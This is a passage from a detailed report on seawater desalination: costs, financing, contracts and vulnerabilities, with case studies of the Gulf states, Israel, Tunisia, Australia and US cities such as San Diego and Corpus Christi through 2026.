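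Saudi Arabia's Shuaibah 3 plant shows how strong this incentive became. The thermal plant opened around 2010, cost $1.64 billion and could make 880,000 cubic metres of water a day. In 2022 its owners agreed to replace it with a reverse osmosis plant that makes 600,000 cubic metres a day, which opened in 2025. Energy Connects' *ACWA Power reconfigures utility to greenfield reverse osmosis plant* reports that closing the old plant would save 22 million barrels of crude oil a year. At $86 a barrel, that oil is worth $1.9 billion, more than the old plant cost to build. The real saving is smaller, because the old plant also generated electricity that other power stations now have to supply.

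S&P Global (2022), a credit rating agency, warned that governments might not renew their contracts with thermal plants, since membranes were now cheaper and had a smaller carbon footprint. But plants last for decades, and reverse osmosis, the membrane method, still makes up only about 23 percent of Dubai's capacity of 555 million imperial gallons (2.5 million cubic metres) a day, according to Palanisamy in Zawya. Dubai wants to raise its membrane capacity to 303 million gallons a day by 2030, mostly at Hassyan. Gulf countries had already decided to desalinate, so cheaper membranes have so far mostly changed how they do it.

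### Israel's drought and its first large plants

Israel had natural sources of fresh water, chiefly the Sea of Galilee and groundwater. A severe drought that began in 1998 depleted them, and in 2000 the government decided to buy desalinated seawater on a large scale. The country's first large plant, at Ashkelon on the Mediterranean, opened in 2005. The company that built it had agreed to sell the water for about 53 cents per cubic metre, when 70 cents was typical for reverse osmosis.

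More plants followed, including Sorek in 2013, which could make 624,000 cubic metres of water a day. It cost $480 million, about half as much per unit of capacity as the average Gulf membrane plant in the World Bank's database. It used 3.4 kWh of electricity per cubic metre, at under 5 cents per kWh, so electricity cost only 16 cents per cubic metre.

Sorek's first-year price of 64 cents was among the lowest in the database, but it overstates how cheap the plant was. The World Bank attributes the low price partly to special delivery conditions and subsidies, as well as to new technology, and says the price later rose above 90 cents. It also estimates that the water would have cost $1.05 if the builders had earned Californian wages.

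Recent prices vary a good deal between plants. Ynet's *Algae crisis forces Israel to pay 50% more for desalinated water* reports that Israel normally pays 1.5 to 2.7 shekels per cubic metre (very roughly 45 to 90 cents). The State Comptroller of Israel's *Regulation and Oversight of Seawater Desalination Facilities* (2024) puts the state's purchases in 2022 at about 1.5 billion shekels. The five large plants at the time could make about 600 million cubic metres a year, so the average price was at least 2.5 shekels, or around 75 cents.

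In January 2026 a sixth plant, Sorek B, reached its full output of 200 million cubic metres a year. Globes' *Water supply hit as 5 desalination plants shut down* puts the capacity of all six at 797 million. According to Globes, the commonly cited figure of 70 to 80 percent for desalination's share of Israel's water refers to household and municipal use. The country needs about 2.3 billion cubic metres a year for all purposes, according to The Times of Israel's *Desalination plant in central region goes into full operation*, and even at full capacity the plants would supply only 35 percent of that.

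### How state guarantees lowered the price

Private companies own all six plants, but the state carries much of the risk. The World Bank says government guarantees helped Israel get record-low bids. A company that has to find its own customers might lose them after a few wet winters, so its lenders would charge more interest. If the state promises to buy the water for 25 years, lenders can be fairly sure of being repaid.

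Sorek's construction cost gives an idea of what a lower interest rate is worth. Repaying $480 million over 25 years at 5 percent interest takes $34 million a year, or 15 cents per cubic metre if the plant always runs at full capacity. At 12 percent, the rate the World Bank generally assumes for thermal plants, it takes 27 cents. The 12-cent difference is nearly a fifth of Sorek's first-year price. Guaranteed sales also matter because the repayment per cubic metre would double if the state bought only half the water.

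Cost and policy are hard to separate in Israel. Desalinated water was cheap there partly because engineers had improved the membranes and partly because the government had made the investment safe.

### How much of Israel's change came from lower cost

Israel ordered its first large reverse osmosis plants after a drought, when the technology had already been getting cheaper for two decades. If cost had been the main obstacle, the orders would probably have come gradually as the price fell. The World Bank adds that Israel wanted a secure supply of its own because of its hostile surroundings, but that was as true in 1980 as in 2000.

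Household bills suggest that Israel could have paid more for desalinated water. From January 2026 a family of four using 16 cubic metres a month pays 150.4 shekels for water and sewage, according to Haredim 10's *Water Authority* (2025), or 9.4 shekels per cubic metre. Desalinated water costs 2.5 shekels per cubic metre, about a quarter of that. If the plants charged twice as much, as they would if costs were roughly at their 1982 level rather than their 2002 level, the average bill would rise by about a fifth, because three-quarters of household water comes from the sea. Voters would have complained, but a rich country facing dry taps would probably have paid.

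Thermal plants would have been harder for Israel to afford, because in 2000 it had no supply of cheap oil like the Gulf's. A flash plant uses 9 to 12.5 kWh/m³, so at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its energy alone would cost 63 to 88 cents per cubic meter, more than the full price of water from Ashkelon. Israel might still have built a few thermal plants for its coastal cities, but probably not enough to supply most of its households.

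The share of each cause cannot be reliably quantified. Most likely, lower costs made a large programme acceptable, the drought determined when it started, and guaranteed purchases reduced the price further and kept plants being built after the rain returned. Israel therefore only partly supports the claim, because falling costs came first but did not lead to adoption until the government had an urgent reason to act.

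### Why the same technology strains Tunisia

Desalinated water costs about 3.5 dinars (around $1.20) per cubic metre in the Tunisian coastal cities of Sfax, Sousse and Gabès, according to Bahoury (2026) in *Dessalement en Tunisie*. That is more than even Israel's most expensive plants normally charge, although Tunisia draws on the same sea and can buy the same membranes. Bahoury thinks few states can afford to pass this cost on to their citizens.

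A family using 16 cubic metres a month, like the one in the Israeli example, would owe 56 dinars for producing the water, before any charge for pipes or sewage. That is about a tenth of Tunisia's monthly minimum wage. If the government charges less, it must cover the difference from a strained budget, and that subsidy grows with every new plant.

Part of Tunisia's higher cost may come from interest, because lenders charge more to governments they consider likely to default, and a guarantee from such a government does less to lower the rate. Tunisia has built the plants anyway because it needs the water, so high cost hasn't prevented adoption there either. But even after the fall in energy use, which helped both countries equally, Tunisians still can't easily pay for the water.

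### What the 2026 war showed about Gulf plants

A country that depends on desalination has to keep its plants running, but the Gulf's plants stand in the open along the coast, mostly within 350 kilometres of Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and within days missiles or falling debris had damaged a plant in Kuwait and another in the Emirates. Fortune (2026) reported that the damage appeared to come from attacks on nearby ports or from intercepted drones, and both plants kept running.

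Iran said that an American strike on a desalination plant on Qeshm Island had reduced the water supply to 30 villages. The United States denied responsibility, according to Scientific American's *War in Iran spotlights the risk to drinking water for millions*. A day later, Bahrain accused Iran of damaging one of its plants. International law forbids attacks on drinking water installations, but it gave the plants little protection.

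Kuwait's government confirmed damage to a power and desalination plant at the end of March (Essaid 2026, *Kuwait power and desalination plant hit in Iranian strike*) and blamed Iran for hitting another in early April. Iran's Revolutionary Guards denied the April attack (Washington Examiner 2026, *Kuwait says Iran damaged a desalination plant in another attack*). The attacks resumed in July after a ceasefire collapsed. A fire on 18 July forced several generating units to shut down (Gambrell and Ezzidin 2026, *Desalination plants, a vital source of Mideast drinking water, come under attack*). According to the government, Iran struck Kuwaiti power and water plants on 20 July for the fourth day in a row (Naharnet 2026, *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday*).

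The damage was less disastrous than many had feared. Early in the war, CSIS judged that the fighting had not materially disrupted the region's water supply. In late July, MEES, an energy newsletter, reported that Kuwait had kept power cuts to a minimum despite temperatures above 45°C. Each Gulf state has dozens or hundreds of plants, so when one is damaged, other plants can often make up for it. But some of the largest plants serve a million people or more, and repairs to pumps or membrane buildings can take weeks.

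Stored water would not last that long in most of these countries. CSIS considers storage in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar too small for a serious interruption. The Emirates planned in 2017 to store enough for two days of normal use, or 16 to 45 days under emergency rationing. Sharing steam with power stations once made thermal desalination plants affordable, but it also means that an attack on a power station can stop the water supply.

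Replacing thermal plants with membranes removes the need for steam, but it makes the supply more sensitive to dirty seawater. In 2008 and 2009 a bloom of algae shut down several plants in Oman and the Emirates for up to two months. An oil spill could do the same, and Iraqi forces released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf in 1991. Even so, the Emirates have no other source that could replace desalination. In June 2026, during the war, they were considering further plants at Hassyan and Fujairah, according to MEED's *UAE signals desalination expansion plans* (2026).

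### How algae stopped most of Israel's plants

Israel's plants proved vulnerable even without an attack. At the end of August 2026, cloudy seawater, probably full of microscopic algae from the Nile Delta, spread along the coast and threatened to clog the membranes. All six large plants draw from the same stretch of sea, and at the worst point five were shut. Only Hadera, the northernmost, kept running throughout.

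The national water company pumped more from the Sea of Galilee and from wells. At first it reduced the supply to farms in the south, and some towns reported low pressure. Ynet's *Desalination crisis deepens as algae threaten Israel’s last fully operating coastal plant* later described supplies to homes and farms as normal and said municipalities had been asked to use 10 percent less water. Israel could manage the shortage because it had kept its natural water sources, which Kuwait and Qatar largely lack.

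An official at the Water Authority, the government regulator, told JNS that Israel hadn't seen such a bloom for 20 or 30 years. But smaller events were common. The State Comptroller had already counted 18 episodes of very cloudy water in 2024 and criticised the Water Authority for failing to complete a master plan for the water sector in over 13 years.

Private ownership made the emergency more expensive. The Water Authority raised the price to about 4 shekels per cubic metre, nearly 50 percent above the usual maximum, and promised to compensate companies for damaged membranes. Some plants had previously earned money by switching off when electricity was short, and *The Impact of Electricity Load Shedding Programs in a Desalination-Based Water Sector* reports that, under its contracts, the Water Authority could only ask them to keep producing. The environmental group Adam Teva V'Din argues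 that Israel should spend more on wells and other backup sources, and judge them as insurance instead of by the everyday cost of their water.

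## Australia, where drought plants were built and then stood idle

Australia's large coastal cities ordered six seawater desalination plants during one long drought, and several then stood idle for years. All six use reverse osmosis, and they opened after the technology's energy use had fallen close to today's level. Yet Perth runs its plants steadily, while Melbourne took no water from its plant for the first four years.

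### How one drought led to six plants

Melbourne Water's *2026/27 Desalinated Water Order Advice* (2026) dates Australia's Millennium Drought to 1997–2009. At the worst point, Melbourne's reservoirs were about a quarter full. Cities restricted how people could use water, especially in gardens. The Productivity Commission's *Australia's Urban Water Sector* (2011), a report by the federal government's independent economic advisers, estimates that the restrictions cost the country more than A$1 billion a year in lost use of water alone.

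Perth decided to build its first plant in 2004 and opened it in 2006. The other cities waited longer, then ordered theirs at almost the same time. In 2006 Sydney's dams were losing about 2 percent of their capacity every month, according to Sydney Water's *Australia's urban water sector* (2011). The Victorian Government announced Melbourne's plant on 19 June 2007, when the city's reservoirs were 29 percent full. It signed the contract two years later, and the plant passed its last tests in December 2012. The drought had ended about three years earlier, which nobody could have foreseen in 2007.

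Under this kind of pressure, which a serious AI accident might also create, governments tended to order large plants. In 2004 the Gold Coast council planned a plant that would produce 50,000 cubic metres a day, and Queensland's state government raised that to 125,000, according to Eco-Business' *Minister seeks review of Gold Coast desalination operation*. The plant became part of an A$9 billion water network that also included a recycled water scheme, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Maintenance of water infrastructure assets*. Adelaide built enough capacity to meet 80 percent of its demand, partly because the federal government offered a conditional A$328 million grant.

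The table gives the year each government decided to build, followed by the Productivity Commission's figures. The last column shows cost divided by capacity.

| Plant | Decision | Completed | Capacity (million m³ a year) | Share of the area's 2009–10 use | Cost (A$ million) | Cost per m³ of yearly capacity (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth, Kwinana | 2004 | 2006 | 45 | 18% | 387 | 8.60 |
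| Gold Coast | 2006 | 2009 | 49 | 25% | 1,200 | 24.50 |
| Sydney | 2007 | 2010 | 90 | 18% | 1,890 | 21.00 |
| Melbourne | 2007 | 2012 | 150 | 43% | 3,500 | 23.30 |
| Adelaide | 2007 | 2012 | 100 | 80% | 1,830 | 18.30 |
| Perth, Binningup | 2007 | 2012 | 100 | 40% | 1,400 | 14.00 |

Australia's first plant was by far the cheapest, even though construction costs usually fall with experience. Some of the difference comes from what each project included, such as the 84-kilometre pipeline covered by Melbourne's price. Ordering five large plants within about two years probably also let builders and suppliers charge more.

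### How much water the plants have made

Melbourne first took water from its plant in 2017. The city ordered 125 million cubic metres in each of the three years from 2019–20, according to Pump Industry (2026). After heavy rain, the order fell to 15 million for 2022–23. Greater Western Water's *Desal water order balances bills and water security* (2022) justified the cut as a way to keep bills stable. The state ordered nothing for the next two years, then 50 million for 2025–26 and a record 150 million for 2026–27. By January 2026 the plant had delivered 505 million cubic metres, about a quarter of what it could have made since it opened.

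The Gold Coast plant has been on standby since October 2010, according to Water.desalination+reuse (2018). Its operators can bring it to full output within 72 hours. The Queensland Government's *Desalination Plant to fire back up for critical works* describes how the plant supplied Brisbane during floods in 2011 and 2013, when the city's main treatment plant had to close. It ran again for about three months from November 2019 as reservoirs fell, and during the floods of 2022. Seqwater (2026), the regional supplier, spent part of 2025 planning to expand it.

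Sydney shut its plant in 2012 and restarted it in 2019, during another drought. The owner, Sydney Desalination Plant, has kept it running since because bushfires, floods and maintenance work have affected the water from the dams. In 2023 a new licence made continuous operation permanent. *One percent price increase to customers will support SDP's new flexible role* (2023), from the state's price regulator, IPART, describes the plant's change from a drought measure to flexible full-time operation.

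Adelaide usually runs its plant at minimum output, making 5.3 million cubic metres over nine months. The plant first went into full operation in December 2019, when the federal government paid A$100 million so that the city would leave River Murray water to farmers upstream, according to AdelaideAZ's *Adelaide desalination plant in first full output mode in 2019*. A local drought then brought it to full capacity in January 2025. Even so, Adelaide's reservoirs were only 39.5 percent full that June, their lowest level at that time of year since 2000, the Bureau of Meteorology found. Susan Close, then the state's deputy premier, said in an interview carried by WillyWeather that the city was much better off than in the Millennium Drought. She partly credited the plant, but the Murray was also not in drought this time.

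### What an idle plant costs

A standby plant still needs staff and maintenance, and its owners have to repay the money they borrowed to build it, which usually costs much more. Queensland spent A$12.7 million on running the Gold Coast plant in 2021–22, according to the Queensland Parliament. Repaying the plant's A$1.2 billion construction cost over 25 years at 5 percent interest would take about A$85 million a year. Queensland's water minister estimated that standby saved about A$10 million a year compared with running the plant at a third of its capacity, but warned that frequent stops and starts could damage it.

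Sydney's plant is also expensive to keep available. IPART's draft decision, *Prices for Sydney Desalination Plant's Water Supply Services* (2023), puts the fixed charge at about A$423,000 a day, or A$154 million a year, excluding the cost of connecting to the electricity network.

Melbourne's contract separates the cost of having a plant from the cost of using it. The Victorian Government's *Victorian Desalination Project* explains that AquaSure, the private company that financed and built the plant, receives two payments. The water security payment covers construction and upkeep, and the state owes it even if it orders no water, provided the plant could have delivered water. The water usage payment covers the extra cost of producing the water the state orders.

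*Melbourne Water Final Decision* (2026), from Victoria's price regulator, the Essential Services Commission, allows A$2,433 million in operating costs for security payments over the five years from July 2026. In its draft decision, the regulator treated a further A$621 million as capital spending, which customers repay over a longer period. The two amounts average about A$611 million a year in 2025–26 prices. Dividing this by the amount of water gives the fixed cost per cubic metre.

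| Year's order | Water (million m³) | Fixed cost per m³ (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, as for 2026–27 | 150 | 4.07 |
| Moderately dry, as for 2025–26 | 50 | 12.22 |
| Wet, as for 2022–23 | 15 | 40.73 |
| Very wet, as for 2024–25 | 0 | no water for A$611 million |

The table uses the same yearly charge for every order, although the actual payments have varied. At the plant's average output so far, about 39 million cubic metres a year, the fixed cost would be nearly A$16 per cubic metre, before electricity and other usage costs. The yearly charge is about A$255 for each of the 2.4 million water customers who ultimately pay Melbourne Water's prices.

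Even the dry-year figure is far above the price the public was given when the state signed the contract. WaterWorld's *Australia desalination project delivers value for money* gave a price of A$1.37 per cubic metre if the state took the full 150 million cubic metres every year. That price is A$5.7 billion divided by all the water the plant could make in nearly 28 years. The A$5.7 billion is a discounted total, which counts a payment due in 2035 as much less than the same payment in 2009, but the calculation counts water produced in 2035 in full. The undiscounted payments come to A$23.9 billion including future inflation, or A$5.74 per cubic metre.

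An explanatory note published by the Essential Services Commission compares the security payment to buying a call option, which is the right to purchase something later on agreed terms. On this view, Melbourne benefits from the payment even in a year when it orders no water, because it could have ordered some.

### Whether the insurance was worth its price

The Productivity Commission concluded that governments could have delayed many of the projects, made them smaller or found cheaper water, though it accepted that some of the plants might have been appropriate. Cities could have bought water from farmers or drawn more from aquifers, and governments had ruled out recycled drinking water because of public opposition. The Commission estimated that building desalination plants too early, too large or ahead of cheaper sources would cost A$3.2 to A$4.2 billion over 20 years in Melbourne and Perth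 combined.

The Commission's alternative was to pay for flexibility by choosing a site, finishing the design and getting the permits, then waiting to see whether it rained before starting construction. Economists call this a real options approach, and the Commission estimated that it could save Melbourne and Perth about A$1.1 billion over ten years. Sydney had tried something similar. A 2006 review estimated that waiting to commit to a plant until the dams were 30 percent full, instead of 48 percent, would save A$1.1 billion. The government waited until the dams had fallen to 34 percent, but it still signed the contract after they had recovered to 57 percent.

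Sydney Water replied that the city couldn't have risked waiting. The plant would take three years to build, and the 2006 plan had assumed that a plant ordered when the dams were about 30 percent full would be ready before they reached 15 percent. At a loss of 2 percent a month, the dams would fall that far in less than eight months. Sydney Water also said that desalination was the cheapest large source available and the quickest to build. Recycled drinking water would have cost at least twice as much, because the city would have had to pump it uphill to the dams.

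The rapid decline is a good argument against waiting, but it also means a late order gives little protection. At 2 percent a month, dams that are 34 percent full run dry in 17 months, about half the time needed to build the plant. To be safe at that rate, Sydney would have had to order the plant when its dams were more than 70 percent full, when few voters would have seen the need. Having the design and permits ready would have helped only if it made the building time much shorter.

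The Victorian Government argues that Melbourne's plant is meant to keep reservoirs from reaching critical levels. The plant can supply only about a third of the city's demand, so in a long drought Melbourne also needs plenty of water already in storage. Melbourne Water tested possible desalinated water orders for 2026–27 against 112 sequences of river flow. Storage was below 75 percent in November 2027 in 64 percent of the sequences with no order, compared with 27 percent with the full order. Even with no order for 2026–27, storage fell below the critical level of 45 percent in only 1 percent of the sequences, because the city could still order more water in the following years.

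Insurance can be worth buying even if the disaster never comes, so the idle years alone don't show whether the plants were worth their price. The Commission's case looks strongest in Melbourne, which paid for its plant for more than four years before using it and could probably have kept a later or smaller one in reserve for much less. That judgement depends partly on hindsight, though. According to Sydney Water, the Commission conceded in its draft report that no government can time its plants to avoid the wet years.

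### Why Perth's plants keep running

Perth's rainfall has never fully recovered. Before the 1970s, about 420 million cubic metres of water flowed into the city's dams each year, but since 2010 the average has been 76 million, according to IDRA's *Wet winter belies true impact of declining streamflow to Perth dams* (2025). In 2025, only 35 million had arrived by mid-September, despite the wettest winter in 30 years, because years of dry autumns and springs had left the ground so dry that it absorbed much of the rain. The long-term decline in annual flow is more than twice the combined capacity of Perth's two desalination plants.

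Perth has therefore used its plants in wet years as well as dry ones. In 2012–13 they supplied 96 million cubic metres, while Melbourne and Sydney took nothing from theirs, according to the International Desalination Association's *Desalination Fact Sheet* (2019). Perth's plants now provide around half of its drinking water, according to the Government of Western Australia's *State Waterwise Plan* (2026), so desalination is close to being the city's default source. A third plant, at Alkimos, should add 50 million cubic metres a year from 2028. *WA's new major water source is coming*, from the state utility Water Corporation, gives declining rainfall and a growing population as the reasons for building it.

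Steady use also makes each cubic metre much cheaper. At 5 percent interest over 25 years, repaying the cost of the Kwinana plant takes about A$27 million a year, or 61 cents per cubic metre at full output. On the same terms, repaying the cost of the Gold Coast plant, which supplied only 2.8 million cubic metres in 2012–13, takes about A$30 per cubic metre.

The Productivity Commission had included Perth among the cities that built too early, and a delay might still have saved money. But the cheaper alternative now looks less dependable. Water Corporation is reducing its use of groundwater while household demand is at its highest in nearly a decade. One of the utility's planners says in Inside Water's *How Western Australian water planning is shaping the state's future* that climate scenarios once considered the worst case are now almost the likely ones.

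All five cities bought the same technology within a few years of one another, so differences in efficiency can't explain why they used it so differently. The drought was enough to get the plants built, often at a high price, but only a lasting water shortage made cities use them routinely.

Melbourne may now be coming to rely on desalination, as Perth does. Demand on its water system grew by 17 percent in the decade to 2024–25, and in the year to September 2025 its reservoirs fell from 90 to 73 percent full, the steepest annual drop since the Millennium Drought. Melbourne Water forecasts that the city will need the desalination plant's full 150 million cubic metres in 2027–28 and again in 2028–29. It also expects the city will probably have to build another source of water within ten years.

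## The United States, where seawater plants remain exceptions

American cities can buy the same membranes as Israel and Perth, sometimes from the same companies, yet very few use desalinated seawater. Plants cost more to build in the United States, and most cities still have a cheaper source of water. Utilities compare the price of desalination with that of their cheapest alternative, so they can still reject it even after it becomes much less expensive.

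### Why the same technology costs more in America

The World Bank's average prices, $0.98 per cubic metre on the Mediterranean and $1.82 on the Atlantic and Pacific, are only a rough guide to American prices, because not all the Atlantic and Pacific plants are American. A study from US national laboratories, *Pipe Parity Analysis of Seawater Desalination in the United States* (2021), compared three American plants directly with one in Israel. Their energy use did not differ dramatically. Some of the American plants produced more expensive water because they had cost so much to build, including land and permits.

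The largest American seawater plant, at Carlsbad near San Diego, opened in 2015 and cost about $1 billion, including a 16-kilometre pipeline. It can make about 56,000 acre-feet (69 million cubic metres) of water a year, according to *Arizona's salty solution for its water future* (Klepp, 2026). Repaying $1 billion over 25 years at 5 percent interest takes about $1.03 per cubic metre at full output. The same calculation gives 15 cents for Israel's Sorek plant. IDE Technologies, the Israeli company that built Sorek, also designed the Carlsbad plant, so a lack of expertise can't explain the gap. Size explains some of it, because Sorek can make more than three times as much water.

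Electricity prices can also make one plant more expensive to run than another that uses the same amount of power. Sorek's electricity cost about 16 cents per cubic metre of water, but the same amount of electricity would cost 51 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What San Diego pays for a dependable supply

San Diego once got nearly all its water from the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a wholesaler that imports it from the Colorado River and northern California. During a drought in 1991, Metropolitan cut its deliveries by almost a third. In 2012 the San Diego County Water Authority agreed to buy water from the Carlsbad desalination plant for 30 years.

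In 2016, the plant's first full year, this water cost about $2,100 to $2,400 per acre-foot ($1.73 to $1.92 per cubic metre), depending on how much the authority bought. Treated water from Metropolitan cost about $940 ($0.76). Under the take-or-pay contract, the authority must pay for at least 48,000 acre-feet a year if the plant can deliver them, even when the authority's reservoirs are full. At 2016 prices, this minimum purchase costs about $68 million a year more than the same amount of imported water, or around $21 for each person in the county.

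Whether this is a reasonable price for insurance depends on how often the imported supply fails. If a severe shortage comes once every 20 years, customers pay almost $1.4 billion extra for each one. The plant supplies only about a tenth of the county's water, so it would reduce the shortage but not prevent it.

Unlike Melbourne's, Carlsbad's contract keeps its plant in steady use. *Pipe Parity Analysis* found that how fully a plant was used affected the lifetime cost of its water more than any other factor. But San Diego's customers bear the risk, because they must buy the expensive water even in wet years. By 2025 Metropolitan's price had risen to about $1,400 per acre-foot, but Carlsbad's water still cost far more, since its price also rises with inflation.

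### How Tampa Bay and Santa Barbara came to build plants

In the 1990s, cities around Tampa Bay in Florida got most of their water from wells, which were drying out nearby lakes and wetlands. The regional regulator made the cities pump less and paid about half the cost of a desalination plant. The wells were still cheaper, but the cities could no longer take as much water from them.

The developers of the Tampa Bay plant promised water for about 45 cents per cubic metre in the first year, one of the lowest prices in the world at the time. The plant uses cooling water from a power station, and the bay is less salty than the open ocean. But three companies involved in building it went bankrupt, and when it started up in 2003 its membranes clogged because the equipment for cleaning the seawater was inadequate. The plant didn't work properly until the end of 2007, about five years late, and its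 construction cost had risen from about $110 million to nearly $160 million. It can supply about a tenth of the region's water, but the utility runs it much less when rivers and wells provide enough.

Santa Barbara, California, built its desalination plant during a drought, as the Australian cities later did. The plant cost $34 million and ran for only a few months in 1992 before rain refilled the reservoirs. The city then kept it in reserve for 25 years and sold some of the equipment.

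Santa Barbara restarted the plant in 2017 because of another drought. By then the plant needed $72 million of work, more than twice its original construction cost. Repaying that over 25 years at 5 percent interest would cost about $1.33 for each cubic metre the plant can now make. A plant in long-term storage therefore gives less protection than its original price suggests, unless its owner keeps paying to maintain it. The city still uses the plant, which can meet about 30 percent of the city's water demand.

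### Why California rejected the Huntington Beach plant

Poseidon Water, the company that developed Carlsbad, wanted to build a similar plant at Huntington Beach in Orange County, south of Los Angeles. Water News Network's *Why Desalination Alone Won’t Water The West* put the cost at nearly $1 billion and said the plant could be running as soon as 2020. In 2022 the California Coastal Commission, which controls building along the shore, rejected the proposal after about 20 years of planning.

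WestWater Research's *Desal has a lot of potential* (2026) attributes the commission's decision to high costs, uncertain demand and the environmental effects of the discharge. It puts the plant's size at 100 million gallons a day, but Poseidon planned to make only 50 million gallons (189,000 cubic metres) of fresh water a day. The larger figure is probably the plant's planned seawater intake.

The doubts about demand were reasonable. Northern and central Orange County sits on a large aquifer that meets about three-quarters of its water needs, and the county refills it partly with recycled wastewater. Later in 2022 the same commission approved a much smaller desalination plant at Dana Point, in the south of the county, where the local utility imports most of its drinking water. The projects also differed in their effects on marine life, but the decisions are consistent with a stronger case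 for desalination where there are fewer alternatives.

### Why Corpus Christi rejected its plant twice

Corpus Christi, an oil-refining city on the Texas coast, came much closer to running out of water. The Texas Tribune's *Corpus Christi desalination costs soared during water crisis* (2026) traces the city's plan for a seawater plant to 2018, when a committee of large companies and public officials promised to make the city "drought proof". Under the plan, the biggest water users, including the refiners Valero and Citgo, would pay for the plant, and a secure supply would attract more industry.

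By early 2026, after five years of drought, Corpus Christi's reservoirs were down to 15 percent of their combined capacity. Projections that spring showed an emergency only months away, in which customers would have to cut their water use by a quarter. Even so, the city council voted 5–4 in June against applying for up to $120 million in federal grants, according to *Corpus Christi declines to seek grant for new water plant* (DeGuzman, 2026). On 1 September, it voted 5–3 against the plant itself, a year after first rejecting it.

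Opponents objected to the plant's cost and its salty discharge into Corpus Christi Bay, according to *Corpus Christi again rejects desalination plant* (DeGuzman, 2026). Residents of Hillcrest, the historically Black neighbourhood where the plant was to be built, fought the project. DeGuzman puts the cost at almost $1 billion, while *Inner Harbor desalination project fails again* (Bishop, 2026) mentions a potential $3.6 billion, which probably includes interest and decades of running costs.

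Even the lower figure is very high for a plant that would make 30 million gallons (114,000 cubic metres) a day. Repaying $1 billion over 25 years at 5 percent interest would cost about $1.71 per cubic metre, before the city paid for electricity, staff or membranes. That is about 11 times the figure for Sorek. The federal grants would have covered at most about an eighth of the construction cost.

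Rain had also weakened the case for the plant by the September vote. The reservoirs had recovered to 48 percent, though projections still showed an emergency in the autumn of 2028. The plant couldn't have opened until 2030, too late for the emergency that was the best argument for building it. As in Sydney, the city would have had to commit well before the danger was obvious.

Cancelling the plant is expensive too. The city has drawn $235 million of a $757 million state loan. *Corpus Christi Could Owe Texas $235M for Failed Desalination Plant* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the city may have to repay this with $72 million in interest. It has spent only $50 million of the money, so it would lose about $122 million, including the interest, if it returned the rest. Some city leaders want to revive the project to avoid repaying the loan, while council member Sylvia Campos wants to return the money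 and end the project permanently.

The plant's future depends partly on the city's elections. In November 2026 voters approved water charges for large industrial users, but the charges won't take effect for at least five years (Baddour, Cihak and Salazar, 2026, *Corpus Christi approves water charges for industrial giants*). Eight of the nine council seats were still undecided at the start of December (KRIS 6 News, 2026, *Early voting begins in Corpus Christi runoff*). Candidates debated desalination before the runoff on 12 December.

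The plant's price contributed to the dispute, but its location and discharge would have caused opposition to a cheaper plant too. The price made it easier to risk relying on rain and on other sources such as wells. A city with as little natural water as Kuwait could not have taken that risk.

### Where cheaper sources are running out

The Colorado River supplies much of the American Southwest, and its flow has fallen by about 20 percent in 25 years. As its water becomes scarcer, desalination looks less expensive by comparison. On 3 June 2026, water agencies in Arizona, California and Nevada signed a framework with the federal government for exchanging water between states.

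Under one possible exchange, Arizona would help pay for the Carlsbad plant to desalinate more water. San Diego would use that water and leave an equal amount in the Colorado River for Arizona, so nobody would need to build a pipeline from the Pacific. Klepp reports that expanding the plant could add 6,000 acre-feet (7.4 million cubic metres) a year, a small amount for a state the size of Arizona. Tucson Weekly's *Racing Against Time* (2026) predicts a very high price unless Arizona signs a long-term contract. Dan Denham, who runs San Diego's water authority, defended the expense by saying the alternative is "to not invest and not have water".

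Mexico also depends on the Colorado River. *Mexico and US Team-Up to Build Desalination Plant* (Calderón and Elmer, 2026) reported in July that both countries were backing a plant in Mexico to reduce Tijuana's reliance on the river. Because the two countries share the Colorado, the United States could benefit from such a plant even though Americans wouldn't drink its water.

The Las Virgenes district, which serves about 70,000 people near Los Angeles, is considering an untested desalination design. It has almost no alternative water supply, and in 2022 it lost 74 percent of its supply from Metropolitan. Engineering News-Record's *California Water Agency Ramps Up Novel Deep-Sea Desalination Plan* (2026) describes the district's plan to put reverse osmosis units as deep as 1,400 feet (427 metres) under the sea. The water pressure at that depth is about 43 bar, well above seawater's osmotic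 pressure of 27 bar, so fresh water would pass through the membranes without a high-pressure pump.

The system still needs energy to pump the fresh water to the surface, at least 1.2 kWh per cubic metre. But it doesn't have to pressurise the brine, and its developer, OceanWell, expects it to use up to 40 percent less energy than a plant on land. The district and six other agencies hope to have it operating by about 2028, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That date looks optimistic, since as of June the company had tested the equipment only in a reservoir.

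IDE Technologies has made a more conventional proposal in Texas. *How Texas Could End Up Paying an Israeli Company Billions for Water* (Baddour and Martin, October 2026) reported that the company hoped to sell desalinated water to Texas and privatise much of the state's supply. A private supplier could take on the construction risk that has troubled Corpus Christi, but someone would still have to commit to buying the water for decades. IDE's work at Carlsbad also suggests that hiring the company that built Israel's plants doesn't bring Israeli prices.

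Paying early for a share of a future plant carries its own risk. Cities and other users had given the Nueces River Authority, a public agency in South Texas, $4.1 million to reserve water from a seawater plant. In July, Lindell (2026) reported in *River authority's budget woes a blow to Corpus Christi* that the plant was not close to construction.

### How a utility compares its options

The World Bank advises planners to rank the ways of ending a water shortage by cost before they choose desalination. Using less water is often the cheapest option, especially on farms. Each further reduction costs more than the last, so desalination may eventually become a growing city's next best choice.

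*Pipe Parity Analysis* calculated the point at which desalination can compete with water conservation in cities. The answer depended heavily on the local cost of conservation, and a small fall in the cost of desalination could change the decision. Cheaper technology therefore matters most where desalination is already nearly competitive. In a city with plentiful river water at a third of the price, even a large fall in the cost of desalination may not change the decision.

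A fair comparison also has to include the costs of shortages and environmental damage. The price of imported water, 76 cents per cubic metre, leaves out the cost of losing that supply during a drought, and the official price of well water leaves out the damage to nearby wetlands. Governments can change how the sources rank by charging for such damage or limiting use of the cheaper source, as Florida's regulator did.

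WestWater Research expects desalination in the United States to remain "a strategy of last resort". The firm earns money by advising on purchases of water rights, which compete with desalination, but the American record so far supports its view.

### Why desalinated seawater can't replace irrigation water

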